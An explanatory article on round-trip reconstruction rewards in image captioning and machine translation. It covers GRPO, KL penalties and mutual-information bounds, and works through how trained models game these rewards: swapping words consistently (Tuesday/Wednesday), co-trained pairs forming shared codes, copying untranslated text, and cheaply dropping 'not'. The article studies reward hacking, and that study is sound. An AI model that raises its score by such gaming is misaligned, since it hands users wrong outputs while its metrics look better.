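# Round-trip reconstruction rewards and how models learn to game them

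## What a round-trip reward measures

A round-trip reward scores a model's output without a human judge. One model turns an input into an output, such as an image into a caption or a French sentence into an English one. A second model tries to rebuild the input from that output alone, and the score is how closely the rebuilt copy matches the original. Training the first model to raise this score requires inputs but no reference captions or paired translations. Researchers have applied the idea to translation, image translation, summarization, computer code and image captioning, and since 2026 to describing language models' internal states in words. People usually want the output itself, but the score measures only how well the second model rebuilds the input from it. A false caption or a wrong translation can still contain everything the second model needs. Training that pushes a model toward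 such outputs ends in reward hacking, where the reward goes up but the model gets no better at the intended task.

In *CycleCap*, Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026) trained an off-the-shelf captioning model on a round-trip reward. Before this training, the model described a photograph as three guinea fowl foraging in a grassy area. Afterward, it described a dry, grassy hillside with sparse vegetation and a few scattered trees, a hazy sky, and birds with dark, spotted feathers and blue heads. The researchers generated an image from each caption, using the same random seed, and judged the one from the longer caption closer to the photograph. The longer caption specifies the slope, season and sky, which "a grassy area" leaves to the image generator.

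The longer caption also ends with a guess that the terrain appears to be part of a savanna or grassland. The reward does not depend on whether the guess is right. The word "savanna" raises the reward if it makes the generator draw the correct dry grass.

In symbols, the input is x. The model in training, or policy, is a function f that produces the output y = f(x). The reconstructor g maps y back to the form of the input, and the reward is

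r = sim(x, g(f(x))),

where sim is some measure of likeness. Krestenitis and colleagues used DreamSim, which compares two pictures in both appearance and content.

For text, the reward can be computed without g writing anything. A language model can assign a probability to any sentence, so the reward can be r = log p(x|y), the log of the probability that the reconstructor assigns to the original given y. If that probability is one half, the reward is −1 bit; if it is one eighth, −3 bits. *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He et al., 2016) used this form. If a reconstructor predicts x with Gaussian noise of a fixed width, raising log p(x|y) is equivalent to lowering the squared error of the rebuilt copy. Perceptual measures such as DreamSim have no such exact equivalent.

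### How a policy learns from the score

Captions consist of discrete words, so the score has no gradient with respect to the caption. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling. The policy assigns a probability to every possible caption. A policy-gradient method samples some captions, scores them, and shifts the policy's parameters in proportion to the reward times the gradient of each caption's log probability, which makes high-scoring captions more likely. The reconstructor is used only to compute the score, so it doesn't need to be differentiable.

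Krestenitis and colleagues used a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Their policy writes eight captions for an image, the generator Stable Diffusion 3 draws a picture from each, and DreamSim compares each picture with the original. Each caption's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four captions score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes the last caption more probable and the first less probable, and leaves the middle two about where they were. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. Older methods trained a separate model to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead.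 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt, because the group is its only standard of comparison.

If all eight captions share an error that lowers their rewards equally, subtracting the average reward cancels its effect, so the policy gets no signal to correct it. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between rewards, including those caused by the image generator's randomness. Krestenitis and colleagues fixed the random seed for each image to reduce that noise.

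Left to itself, such training can ruin the policy's language. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy under a plain reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. The usual restraint is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π₀, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the outputs that π writes. Training then maximizes

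average r − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where the constant β sets the price of moving away.

This objective has an exact solution. For one input, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets it in a few lines, by setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ enforces the rule that probabilities sum to one. Solving for π gives

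π⋆(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The best policy is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this reweighting as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies the result with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and shows that it is the only optimal policy.

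Krestenitis and colleagues set β to 0.04. At that value, if two captions are equally likely under the reference model and one earns 0.1 more reward, the optimal policy produces it exp(0.1/0.04), or about 12, times as often as the other. As β shrinks toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs among those with nonzero probability under the reference model.

GRPO does not settle exactly there, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is roughly equivalent to multiplying β by that standard deviation. If the captions' rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, a β of 0.04 becomes an effective 0.002. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that the more a policy concentrates on one output, the smaller the standard deviation becomes and the less the penalty weighs. This is a problem if the policy is settling on a bad habit.

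### Information, and what it leaves out

The likelihood form of the reward has a precise meaning in terms of mutual information, I(x; y), which is how much a reader learns about the input x from the output y, on average. It equals H(x), the uncertainty about the input before seeing the output, minus H(x|y), the uncertainty after seeing it. If eight photographs are equally likely, a caption that singles out one of them carries three bits of information, while a caption that fits all eight carries none.

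Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, tied this quantity to reconstruction. Write t(x|y) for the true odds of each input given the output. These odds depend on how the policy writes, and usually nobody can compute them. By definition,

I(x; y) = H(x) + average of log t(x|y).

The reconstructor has only its own estimate, p(x|y). For any given output, the average of log t minus the average of log p is a KL divergence, and a KL divergence is never negative. Putting p in place of t can therefore only lower the right-hand side:

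I(x; y) ≥ H(x) + average of log p(x|y).

H(x) depends only on the distribution of inputs, so training does not change it. The average reward is therefore, up to a constant, a lower bound on the mutual information between input and output. The bound is exact when the reconstructor's estimate matches the true probability of x given y, and otherwise the gap measures how far the estimate is from that probability. A policy can raise its reward by putting more information into y, or by putting the same information into a form that g decodes better.

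The bound does not depend on what y means, so the reward measures only whether g can recover the input from y, not whether y is true. For example, a serial number can carry the same information about a photograph of guinea fowl as a sentence describing the birds, provided g has learned which photograph each number identifies.

### The relabeling argument

Mutual information stays the same when someone renames the outputs one for one, and so does the reward. Let s be any permutation of the possible outputs, a rule that swaps them around without merging any two. Replace the policy f with "f, then s", and the reconstructor g with "undo s, then g". The round trip becomes

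g(s⁻¹(s(f(x)))) = g(f(x)).

The permutation cancels, and every input earns exactly the reward it earned before.

Suppose a policy translates French into English and a reconstructor translates the English back into French. An accurate pair turns "La réunion est mardi" into "The meeting is on Tuesday" and then recovers the original. But if the policy writes "Wednesday" for *mardi* and "Tuesday" for *mercredi*, and the reconstructor reverses the swap, every French sentence still comes back word for word. The pair gets a perfect reward even though the English gives the wrong day for the meeting.

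Adding a fluency score, the probability that a language model gives to the English sentence by itself, would do little to prevent the swap, because "The meeting is on Wednesday" is good English. The swap changes the average fluency only if one name is more common than the other. Suppose that among sentences naming either day, 52 percent have Tuesday and 48 percent Wednesday. The swapped translations then lose (0.52 − 0.48) × log₂(0.52/0.48), or about 0.005 bits a sentence, and at equal frequencies they lose nothing. A language model would give a low probability to "Ash Tuesday" and other phrases where the context determines the day, but most sentences about meetings contain no such clue.

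A KL penalty does better here, because the reference model's probabilities are conditional on the French. Suppose it gives "Tuesday" 0.98 and "Wednesday" 0.01 as translations of *mardi*. A policy that always writes "Wednesday" then has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, compared with 0.02 for one that always writes "Tuesday". At a β of 0.04, this difference changes the reward by about 0.18. The two pairs tie on reconstruction, so even a far smaller difference would make the correct one the better solution. However, the knowledge that *mardi* means Tuesday comes from the reference model's training, not from the round trip.

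Work on images ran into the same difficulty. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) introduced CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn one kind of picture into another from two unmatched collections. The paper noted that a realism score alone would let a network match inputs to target images in any random permutation, and it added a round trip to narrow the choice. The round trip excludes mappings that lose information, but it still allows permutations because they lose none. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proved that relabeling a perfect pair of mappings keeps its score perfect, even with the realism terms included, as long as the relabeling leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. Such a relabeling exists whenever two items are equally probable, as in the weekday example.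 The paper also proved the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by a relabeling of this kind.

To test whether networks find these solutions in practice, Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, where the natural answer is to leave each digit unchanged. The network learned to permute them instead, for instance turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2.

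In *The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation*, Guerin, Steinert-Threlkeld and Chemla (2024) likewise argue that a translator that shuffles the target language can fully satisfy the training objective if the reverse translator unshuffles it. The output need not even be in the target language, as long as the reverse translator can recover the original. To study why real systems succeed anyway, they ran experiments on artificial languages built from 1,374 invented words. Round-trip training failed when the two languages had different vocabularies. Matching word frequencies and sharing some words did not fix this, but adding a bilingual dictionary or a small set of paired sentences did. Grouping words by topic in similar ways across the two languages helped somewhat. They conjecture that natural languages have such rich similarities in meaning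 that the correct alignment is easier to find than the shuffled ones. If so, the reward leads to correct translations by exploiting these similarities, and does not ensure correctness on its own.

The resemblance probably helps least with words that occur in nearly identical surroundings, such as months and numbers. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports an example from an early system that learned without paired sentences. The system translated *octobre* as "May" and 1 073 as 1 064 in an otherwise fluent sentence about deaths, which is the sort of mistake a fluency score misses. The paper does not report whether the reverse model turned "May" back into *octobre*, so this may be an ordinary mistake rather than a code shared by the two models.

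Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, proved that one correctly paired example can identify the true mapping between two continuous domains under a sparsity condition, which is roughly that each input feature affects only a few output features. In practice, they recommend up to ten pairs for images of 128 by 128 pixels. The theorem does not apply to a list of names such as the days of the week, where pairing *mardi* with Tuesday still allows a model to swap Thursday and Friday.

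### Frozen and co-trained reconstructors

Relabeling requires both models to change together. Krestenitis and colleagues prevent that by freezing the image generator, so only the captioner learns. A caption that calls the guinea fowl flamingos produces a picture of flamingos, and the reward drops. The generator learned what words mean from captioned pictures, so the captioner has to use words in much the same way for the generator to reproduce the guinea fowl.

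The policy can still learn outputs that work only for g. When g is frozen, the best output for an input x is whichever y leads g closest to x, regardless of what y means to anyone else. Suppose an image generator draws chickens when a caption mentions guinea fowl, but draws guinea fowl when it mentions "small spotted turkeys". The wrong name then earns a higher reward than the right one. If the same generator ignores any number above five, a caption can report nine birds or twelve for the same reward. And if it paints a blue sky unless the text rules one out, a caption gains nothing by mentioning a blue sky that is in the original image. These examples are invented, but each follows directly from the formula. The reward gives the policy no incentive to correct what g misinterprets, ignores or guesses, and sometimes gives it an incentive to exploit those errors.

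Barber and Agakov's co-training procedure alternates between improving the policy with the reconstructor fixed and refitting the reconstructor with the policy fixed. Refitting closes the gap in the bound because the reconstructor adapts to whatever the policy now writes. This adaptation can also let the two models develop a code. If the policy starts writing "Wednesday" for *mardi* half the time, the refitted reconstructor learns to sometimes translate "Wednesday" back to *mardi*, and the penalty for the error shrinks. Xia and colleagues, who update both translation models together, acknowledge that the model that receives a translation may be unable to verify it, since it never sees the original.

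A complete swap is still hard to reach from a good start. If only one model changes, the reward falls, so two competent translators would have to score worse before reaching the swapped solution. Models trained from scratch do not face this barrier, and the reconstruction reward does not favor the correct solution over the swapped one. In practice, the risk should mostly involve words that the starting models already translate more or less at random.

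### What a missing "not" costs

A consistent swap leaves the reward untouched. An omission does lower it, by an amount that has little to do with the harm.

Suppose "not" occurs in 5 percent of sentences, the rest of the sentence gives no hint of it, and the reconstructor has learned the 5 percent rate. A policy that keeps every "not" loses nothing on this count. A policy that always drops it forces the reconstructor to bet, with probability 0.05 on "not" and 0.95 on its absence. For a sentence that had the word, the reward falls by log₂(1/0.05), or 4.32 bits. For every other sentence it falls by log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits. The average loss is

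0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07 ≈ 0.29 bits a sentence.

The same arithmetic applies to dropping "not" from "The shop is not open on Mondays" and from "Do not give this drug to children". Losing an eight-digit batch number from the drug's label, with every digit equally likely, would lower the reward by 8 × log₂10, or 26.6 bits. A policy with room for only the "not" or the batch number therefore keeps the batch number. The likelihood reward weights a detail by how surprising it is to the reconstructor, not by how important it is. If the context hints at the negation, the reconstructor guesses better, and dropping the word lowers the reward even less. Under GRPO, when all the sampled outputs for a sentence drop the word, the equal losses cancel and the policy gets no correction.

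Adding a fluency score further reduces the penalty for dropping "not". Sentences without "not" are more common, so dropping the word raises average fluency by about 0.21 bits. If the two scores had equal weight, this would offset almost three quarters of the loss in reconstruction score. The fluency score does penalize a co-trained pair that reverses every sentence, deleting "not" where it belongs and inserting it everywhere else. Reconstruction would be perfect, but 95 percent of the output would now contain "not", and average fluency would fall by 3.8 bits a sentence. The fluency score doesn't penalize the weekday swap, because the two swapped words are about equally common.

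When the reward is a similarity score, the choice of similarity measure determines how much weight each kind of detail gets. Krestenitis and colleagues trained one captioning model with three different measures and tested it on CapsBench, which checks how many yes-or-no questions about an image a reader can answer from the caption alone. The untrained model scored 69.7. Training with DreamSim raised the score to 72.1, while training with LPIPS, which mainly compares visual structure, lowered it to 64.1. On a separate hallucination test, scored from 0 to 6, a third measure based on the image-and-text model CLIP gave the best result, 3.94, compared with 3.71 for DreamSim and 3.49 for LPIPS.

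## Translation: from quality check to training reward, 1970 to 2026

People used round trips to check translations long before anyone trained a model on them. One bilingual person translates a text, such as a questionnaire, and a second translates it back without seeing the original. A researcher who cannot read the new language then compares the result with the original. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) credits a 1970 paper by Brislin with establishing the method.

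Many more people began using the check as free translation websites spread from the late 1990s. Users who could not read the output tried to judge it by translating it back. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, observed that specialists considered this a bad technique and lay users considered it a good one, but hardly anyone had tested which group was right.

### How well a round trip predicts quality

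Somers took four texts of about 100 sentences each, two from French tourist offices and two from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and used five free online systems to translate each one into another language and back. He scored the translations against human ones, and the returned texts against the originals, using BLEU. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1 (0 to 100 in most later papers). The correlation between the two scores was −0.04, or practically none, so a system's round-trip BLEU score was no guide to the BLEU score of its translation. A second word-matching measure, the F-score, gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers considered far too weak for choosing a system. For two of the texts, the system with the best translation ranked fourth or fifth on the round trip.

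He also tested whether a round trip shows how hard a text is to translate. The three easy texts were the story of Goldilocks, some weather forecasts and a tourist phrase book. Their translations were clearly better than those of three harder texts, but all six texts got about the same round-trip score.

Somers traced this to the systems' habit of translating word by word when they could not analyze a sentence, because word-by-word translation is easy to undo. One English sentence came back from German beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have". It still contained about two thirds of the original's words, enough for a BLEU score of 0.59. In 2006 van Zaanen and Zwarts combined several systems so that the errors of any one would matter less, but they reached the same negative conclusion in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine,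 bi-directional translation*.

BLEU was part of the problem. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example of "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". The meaning survived, but BLEU ranked this round trip 1,947th out of 1,997. Moon and colleagues instead tested two measures that compare sentences by their embeddings, numerical representations in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. Across 22 English–German systems, the correlation between round-trip scores and human ratings rose from 0.80 with BLEU to 0.95 with the better embedding measure. With the other, the correlation stayed above 0.9 even when a much weaker model did the back-translation, while with BLEU it fell to 0.51.

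Even with this improvement, the correlation averaged about 0.65 across eight languages translated from English, and for Chinese it was 0.07. Ordinary BLEU, which needs a human translation to compare with, averaged 0.91. The correlations tended to weaken when Moon and colleagues kept only the best few systems, so a round trip was much better at separating good systems from bad ones than at ranking the good ones. Correlations for single sentences were poor. Using a round trip as a training reward is harder still, because the reward has to compare several translations of one sentence by one model. Crone, Power and Weldon (2021), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, tried a similar method and judged it usable for some language pairs, though not as good as the best alternatives.

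Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, found another cause of the early failures. Older statistical systems copied unknown words straight into the output. A copied word lowers the forward translation's score, but it comes back unchanged and so counts as correct in the round trip. They trained such systems for six language pairs, once with copying and once with unknown words dropped. Rank correlations between forward and round-trip scores were negative for five of the six pairs with copying, but positive for all six without it, ranging from 0.20 to 1.00. These comparisons covered few systems, so the change of sign matters more than the exact values.

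Neural systems copy less, and for one 50-language model, Zhuo and colleagues predicted forward BLEU from round-trip BLEU with an average error of 1.8 points. The predictions were weakest for translation from languages with a moderate amount of training data into languages with little, where people would need them most. The correlation between predicted and actual scores there was 0.22.

By 2026, researchers were again using round-trip translation to benchmark large language models. Skorobogat and colleagues tested three open models, each with and without extended reasoning, and compared the results with users' votes on the website LMArena. The rank correlation across the six entries was 0.94, which means the two rankings differed by a single swap of neighbors. A translated mathematics benchmark had a correlation of −0.09 with the votes. *M-GATE* (2026) translates 100 English sentences into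 29 languages and back, using a separate request for the return translation so that the model cannot see the original. The paper acknowledges that the score mixes the quality of the two translations. Neither benchmark trains a model to raise the score, so good results do not show that the score would remain reliable as a reward.

### Errors that survive the return trip

Two mistakes can cancel out, as in the weekday swap. Somers found a real case in Babelfish, an early translation website, which turned "tit for tat" into the Portuguese "melharuco para o tat" (a *melharuco* is a bird) and then back into "tit for tat". The system translated the idiom word by word in both directions, so the second translation reversed the error in the first.

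The "tat" in that phrase survived the round trip because the system copied it. Zhuo and colleagues show the same thing in an English sentence containing "reclassified" and "Biotech". The weaker of two systems left both words in English in its German translation, and they came back unchanged. The better system wrote "Biotechnologie", which came back as "Biotechnology" and lost points for not matching, so the weaker system scored higher on the round trip. A policy trained on this reward could leave the whole sentence in English, which would reconstruct perfectly without any translation.

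A backward model can also repair a bad translation. Moon and colleagues describe a translation that shortened "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim". The backward model restored the full name because it had learned which name usually follows "Kim". Xia and colleagues print a subtler example from their 2016 system, in which the English sentence mentions "liquefied natural gas schemes". Before round-trip training, the model translated "schemes" as *systèmes*; afterward it used *régimes*, a word that suits pension schemes but not gas projects. The backward model turned both into "systems", so the returned English doesn't show that the French got worse.

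A round trip can miss errors when one language does not mark a distinction that the other does. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) gives Russian translations of an English message that includes "I'm so excited!". The human translator wrote *ya tak rad*, which a man would say, and the model wrote *ya tak rada*, which a woman would say. For "How is your family?" the human used the familiar *tvoya* and the model used the polite *vasha*. English does not mark either difference, so a wrong choice in Russian is not penalized when the text is translated back. If the round trip starts in Russian, the backward model has to guess the speaker's sex or the degree of politeness. A correct guess restores the original wording even though the English never contained the information.

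A good translation can also get a low score because the return leg fails. Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian that Somers found quite acceptable, then translated it back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Even a flawless backward model cannot always avoid this problem. *SemMT* (2020) notes that Chinese and Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and the plural. "I bought the books" can therefore be translated correctly into Japanese and come back as "I bought the book". Training on such cases penalizes a correct translation or pushes the policy to add a clumsy phrase that makes the number explicit.

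### Dual learning

Xia and colleagues turned the check into a training signal in a method they called dual learning. It requires two translation models (one for each direction), a language model for each language, and plenty of unpaired text. One round starts from an English sentence s and goes as follows.

1. The English-to-French model produces its two most probable translations. Call each one s_mid.
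2. A French language model scores each translation for fluency: r₁ is the log probability of s_mid as a French sentence.
3. The French-to-English model scores the reconstruction: r₂ = log P(s|s_mid).
4. The two scores combine into one reward, r = αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂.
5. A policy-gradient step adjusts the English-to-French model according to r. The French-to-English model learns to make s more probable given s_mid, exactly as if a human had supplied the pair.
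6. The round repeats from a French sentence, with the roles of the two models exchanged.

Xia and colleagues set α to 0.005, so fluency hardly counted. Suppose one French candidate has a fluency score of −20 and a reconstruction score of −12, and a clumsier one has −40 and −11. The rewards are

0.005 × (−20) + 0.995 × (−12) = −12.04

0.005 × (−40) + 0.995 × (−11) = −11.15.

The clumsier sentence gets the higher reward, although its probability under the French language model is about 500 million times lower. The French must have stayed readable mostly because of the other constraints on training. Both models began with supervised training on paired sentences. When round-trip training started, half of every batch still consisted of such pairs, and this share gradually fell to zero. Training also scored only the translations to which the policy already assigned the highest probability.

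The rewards are log probabilities, so they are always negative. Each update therefore lowers the probability of both candidates, and lowers the worse one more. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the group's average reward from each candidate's reward.

Xia and colleagues used 12 million English–French sentence pairs and unpaired news text from 2012. The models started from either all the pairs or a random tenth of them. The experiments compared dual learning with ordinary supervised training and with a method that adds machine-made pairs. The first two columns of scores below are BLEU against human translations, and the last two are BLEU between the original sentence and its round-trip translation.

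| Training | English→French | French→English | English→French→English | French→English→French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs, supervised | 25.3 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| 10%, machine-made pairs added | 25.6 | 23.2 | 30.1 | 34.5 |
| 10%, dual learning | 28.7 | 27.5 | 48.9 | 50.4 |
| All pairs, supervised | 29.9 | 27.5 | 39.9 | 45.1 |
| All, machine-made pairs added | 30.4 | 27.7 | 38.2 | 45.4 |
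| All, dual learning | 32.1 | 29.8 | 51.8 | 54.7 |

Dual learning improved translation in every setting. From French into English, dual learning with a tenth of the sentence pairs matched supervised training on all of them. But round-trip scores rose far more than translation scores. With a tenth of the pairs, reconstruction gained 18 to 21 points, while translation gained 3 to 5.

Round trips are no longer a reliable way to compare these systems. The dual-learning system trained on a tenth of the pairs reconstructs English 9 points better than the supervised system trained on all of them, but its French translations are slightly worse.

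The two models may just have settled on wording that is easy to reverse, so these figures do not show that they developed a private code. Before dual learning, the English-to-French model translated "the majority of the growth" as *la plus grande partie de la croissance*, which came back as "most of the growth". Afterward it wrote *la majorité de la croissance*, which came back with "majority" intact. Both are good French, but the second follows the English more closely and so gets a higher reward.

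*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) used dual learning in a much stronger system at Microsoft. The baseline scored 24.2 BLEU. Adding machine-made sentence pairs raised this to 25.6, and adding dual learning raised it to 26.5. The dual learning step combined the round-trip reward with a second technique, which uses real sentence pairs to keep the two models' probabilities consistent with each other, so the reward may account for only part of the gain. The trained system also used round trips to help choose its final output, translating candidate sentences back into Chinese and measuring their similarity to the original. But to establish that the result matched professional translators, Hassan and colleagues hired bilingual people to rate the English directly against the Chinese.

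### Making pairs, and doing without them

The machine-made pairs in these comparisons come from another use of back-translation, which Sennrich and colleagues introduced in 2016. In this method, a French-to-English model translates real French sentences, and an English-to-French model learns to produce the original French from the machine's English. There is no reward, and although errors in the machine's English give the model faulty inputs, its targets are always French written by people. Under a round-trip reward, the policy trains on its own French, so it can learn to repeat its mistakes if the reconstructor can still recover the English from them.

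Dual learning includes a form of back-translation. In step 5, the French-to-English model trains on machine-made French paired with a real English sentence, as in back-translation, but with new pairs in every round. Only the policy's half of the update depends on the reward.

Zhao, Xia and colleagues compared the methods on English and German in *Dual Learning* (2020), starting from 4.5 million sentence pairs. From German into English, supervised training scored 34.2 BLEU, back-translation 37.2 and dual learning 38.1, so most of the gain came from back-translation. From English into German, the scores were 29.8, 30.4 and 32.2, so most of the gain came from dual learning. Back-translation here used fixed pairs made in advance, so the advantage of dual learning could come from the reward, the fresh pairs, or both.

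Back-translation needs an initial backward model, and training one normally requires some paired sentences. Two groups, led by Artetxe and by Lample, found ways to start without paired sentences by adding two components to back-translation, in papers at the same 2018 conference.

One is denoising, in which the model restores a sentence whose words have been shuffled or partly removed. This teaches it the grammar and word order of each language and prepares it to work with its own first translations, which are little more than scrambled words. Denoising alone would teach the model only to repair sentences within each language, not to translate between them.

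The other ingredient is a shared representation. A single encoder turns a sentence in either language into a set of vectors, and a decoder turns those vectors into a sentence in either language. If "cat" and *chat* produce similar vectors, a decoder trained to restore French can also produce French from an English sentence. Artetxe's group started from word vectors that were already aligned across the two languages. Lample's group also trained a second network to identify which language a set of vectors came from, and trained the encoder to produce vectors that the second network would misclassify.

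With this starting point, the models can translate roughly in both directions, and repeated back-translation improves them. The shared representation takes the place of paired sentences. It is least reliable for words that appear in the same contexts, which may be why an early system of this kind translated *octobre* as "May".

### When a wrong translation comes back right

Zhao and colleagues also worked out when dual learning should help. In their model, sentences with the same meaning form a cluster, and a translation is correct if it lands in the right one. Let p be the share of sentences that the forward model translates correctly, and q the share of the resulting translations that the backward model handles correctly. When both models fail, the result may still land in the original cluster by luck or by a shared error. Let δ be the share of double failures where this happens. If the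 two models' errors are independent, the share of sentences that go out wrong and come back right is

δ(1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.6, q = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is 1.2 percent, and these errors go undetected. Another 42 percent are translated correctly in both directions. The remaining 56.8 percent do not return to the original sentence, and in this model only those failures drive the training.

Training can have three effects on a failed round trip. It can produce a correct translation that comes back, produce a wrong translation that now comes back anyway, or leave the failure in place. Zhao and colleagues first consider an ideal case in which no failures remain, and in which the repaired round trips divide between right and wrong translations in the same ratio as before training, here 42 to 1.2. Accuracy would then rise from 60 percent to 42/43.2, or 97 percent. Under these assumptions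 dual learning helps whenever

q > δ/(1 + δ),

which for δ = 0.1 requires a backward model that is right only 9 percent of the time.

The same paper's measurements are less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues counted a sentence as correct if its BLEU score exceeded 10. Of the English sentences that could not be reconstructed from German before dual learning, 30 percent were reconstructed afterward from a correct translation, 28 percent were reconstructed from a wrong one, and 42 percent still failed. For German sentences translated into English and back, the figures were 31, 23 and 45 percent. With a stricter threshold of 20, wrong translations into German outnumbered correct ones, 32 percent to 27.

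So roughly half of the newly successful round trips through German used a translation that scored below the threshold. BLEU gives low scores to legitimate paraphrases, so some of those translations may have been fine. Still, the split would be far more lopsided in the ideal case, and a nearly even one fits poorly with the paper's statement that such errors are improbable under dual learning. Overall accuracy did improve, from 65 to 70 percent into German and from 73 to 77 percent into English.

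The theorem also assumes that any sentence that came back intact from the round trip before training will still do so afterward. Zhao and colleagues found that this held for about 97 percent of sentences going into German and 94 percent of those going into English. But their proof takes for granted that correct translations stay correct, which does not follow from this assumption. Two models that drifted into the weekday swap during training would satisfy the assumption but lose accuracy.

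Their remedy, multi-step dual learning, adds a third language. Suppose the English-to-French and French-to-English models share the weekday swap. An English sentence is translated into Spanish, then into French, and then back into English. The Spanish-to-French model doesn't have this swap, so it uses *mardi* for Tuesday. The French-to-English model turns that into "Wednesday", which doesn't match the original, and training corrects the error. Only the French-to-English model learns from this round trip, through ordinary supervised training on the French sentence and the original English. The method is therefore back-translation through Spanish, not reinforcement learning.

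Zhao and colleagues tested dual learning with and without a third language on United Nations documents in English, French and Spanish. With 2 million sentence pairs for each pair of languages, dual learning added an average of 0.55 BLEU over supervised training, and adding the third language raised the score by another 0.41. With 200,000 pairs, the gains were 1.9 and about 1.5. From English into French, for instance, the score rose from 43.1 to 45.5 and then to 47.2. A third language also brings in more paired sentences, and the experiments do not separate this benefit from that of correcting shared errors. Zhao and colleagues report only BLEU for these tests, not how often a wrong translation still led back to the original sentence.

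### Languages with few paired sentences

Round-trip rewards seem most useful for languages that have few human translations. Attia and Fikri tried them on Central Aymara, Friulian, Wolof, Dyula and Bhojpuri, with Russian, which has more training data, as a comparison. They started with the 600-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200, a translation model that covers 200 languages, and trained them on 6,000 English sentences. For each sentence, the model produced four translations into the target language, then translated each of those back into English four times.

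The reward is chrF++, which measures how many single words, word pairs and short character sequences the returned English shares with the original. Training uses GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.04. The reference model for that penalty is updated every 16 steps, so the penalty slows the policy's drift without keeping it close to its starting point.

One model handles both the forward and return legs, so the reconstructor is fully co-trained. Attia and Fikri describe the training as taking place on the return leg. Taken literally, that rewards the model for rebuilding the English from whatever translation it has, even a bad one, and forward translation improves only because it shares the same parameters. Forward translation did improve. The table gives chrF++ scores (0 to 100) for translations from English, measured against human translations.

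| Language | 600M, before | Back-translation | Round-trip reward | 1.3B, before | Back-translation | Round-trip reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.4 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 28.6 | 28.7 |
| Wolof | 20.7 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| Dyula | 18.0 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| Friulian | 45.8 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.1 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 44.8 |
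| Russian | 48.8 | 53.3 | 52.8 | 50.1 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

Every score rose, by about 3 points on average for both models. Back-translation did about equally well overall. The round-trip reward did better on the three languages where the model was weakest, and worse on Bhojpuri and Russian. Its practical advantage is that it needs only English text, while back-translation needs text in the target language. Both methods need a model that can already translate in both directions to some extent. Attia and Fikri also trained the model on round trips with an ordinary supervised loss instead of the reward. For the smaller model, supervised training raised the average from 33.5 to 35.2, compared with 36.5 for the reward, so it achieved more than half of the gain without reinforcement learning.

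Training with a reward computed on English could in principle turn the translations into nonsense. Attia and Fikri tested for this by scoring the translations with separate language models trained on each target language. Fluency improved in five of the six languages, most in Dyula, and fell slightly in Bhojpuri. They say they also watched for copying, where the model leaves the text in English, but they don't report how often it occurred. Copied English should have lowered the fluency scores, so wholesale copying seems unlikely.

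The printed examples show that training fixed some errors and left others. Asked to translate a sentence about Sweden's forensic medicine agency into Wolof, the untrained model filled its output with one repeated syllable pattern. The trained model produced a real sentence, but it translated back into English as a statement about "the French national bank of Sweden". The agency's Swedish name, *Rättsmedicinalverket*, returned intact because the model had copied it, as the human translator had, and those 20 letters add a good deal to the chrF++ score.

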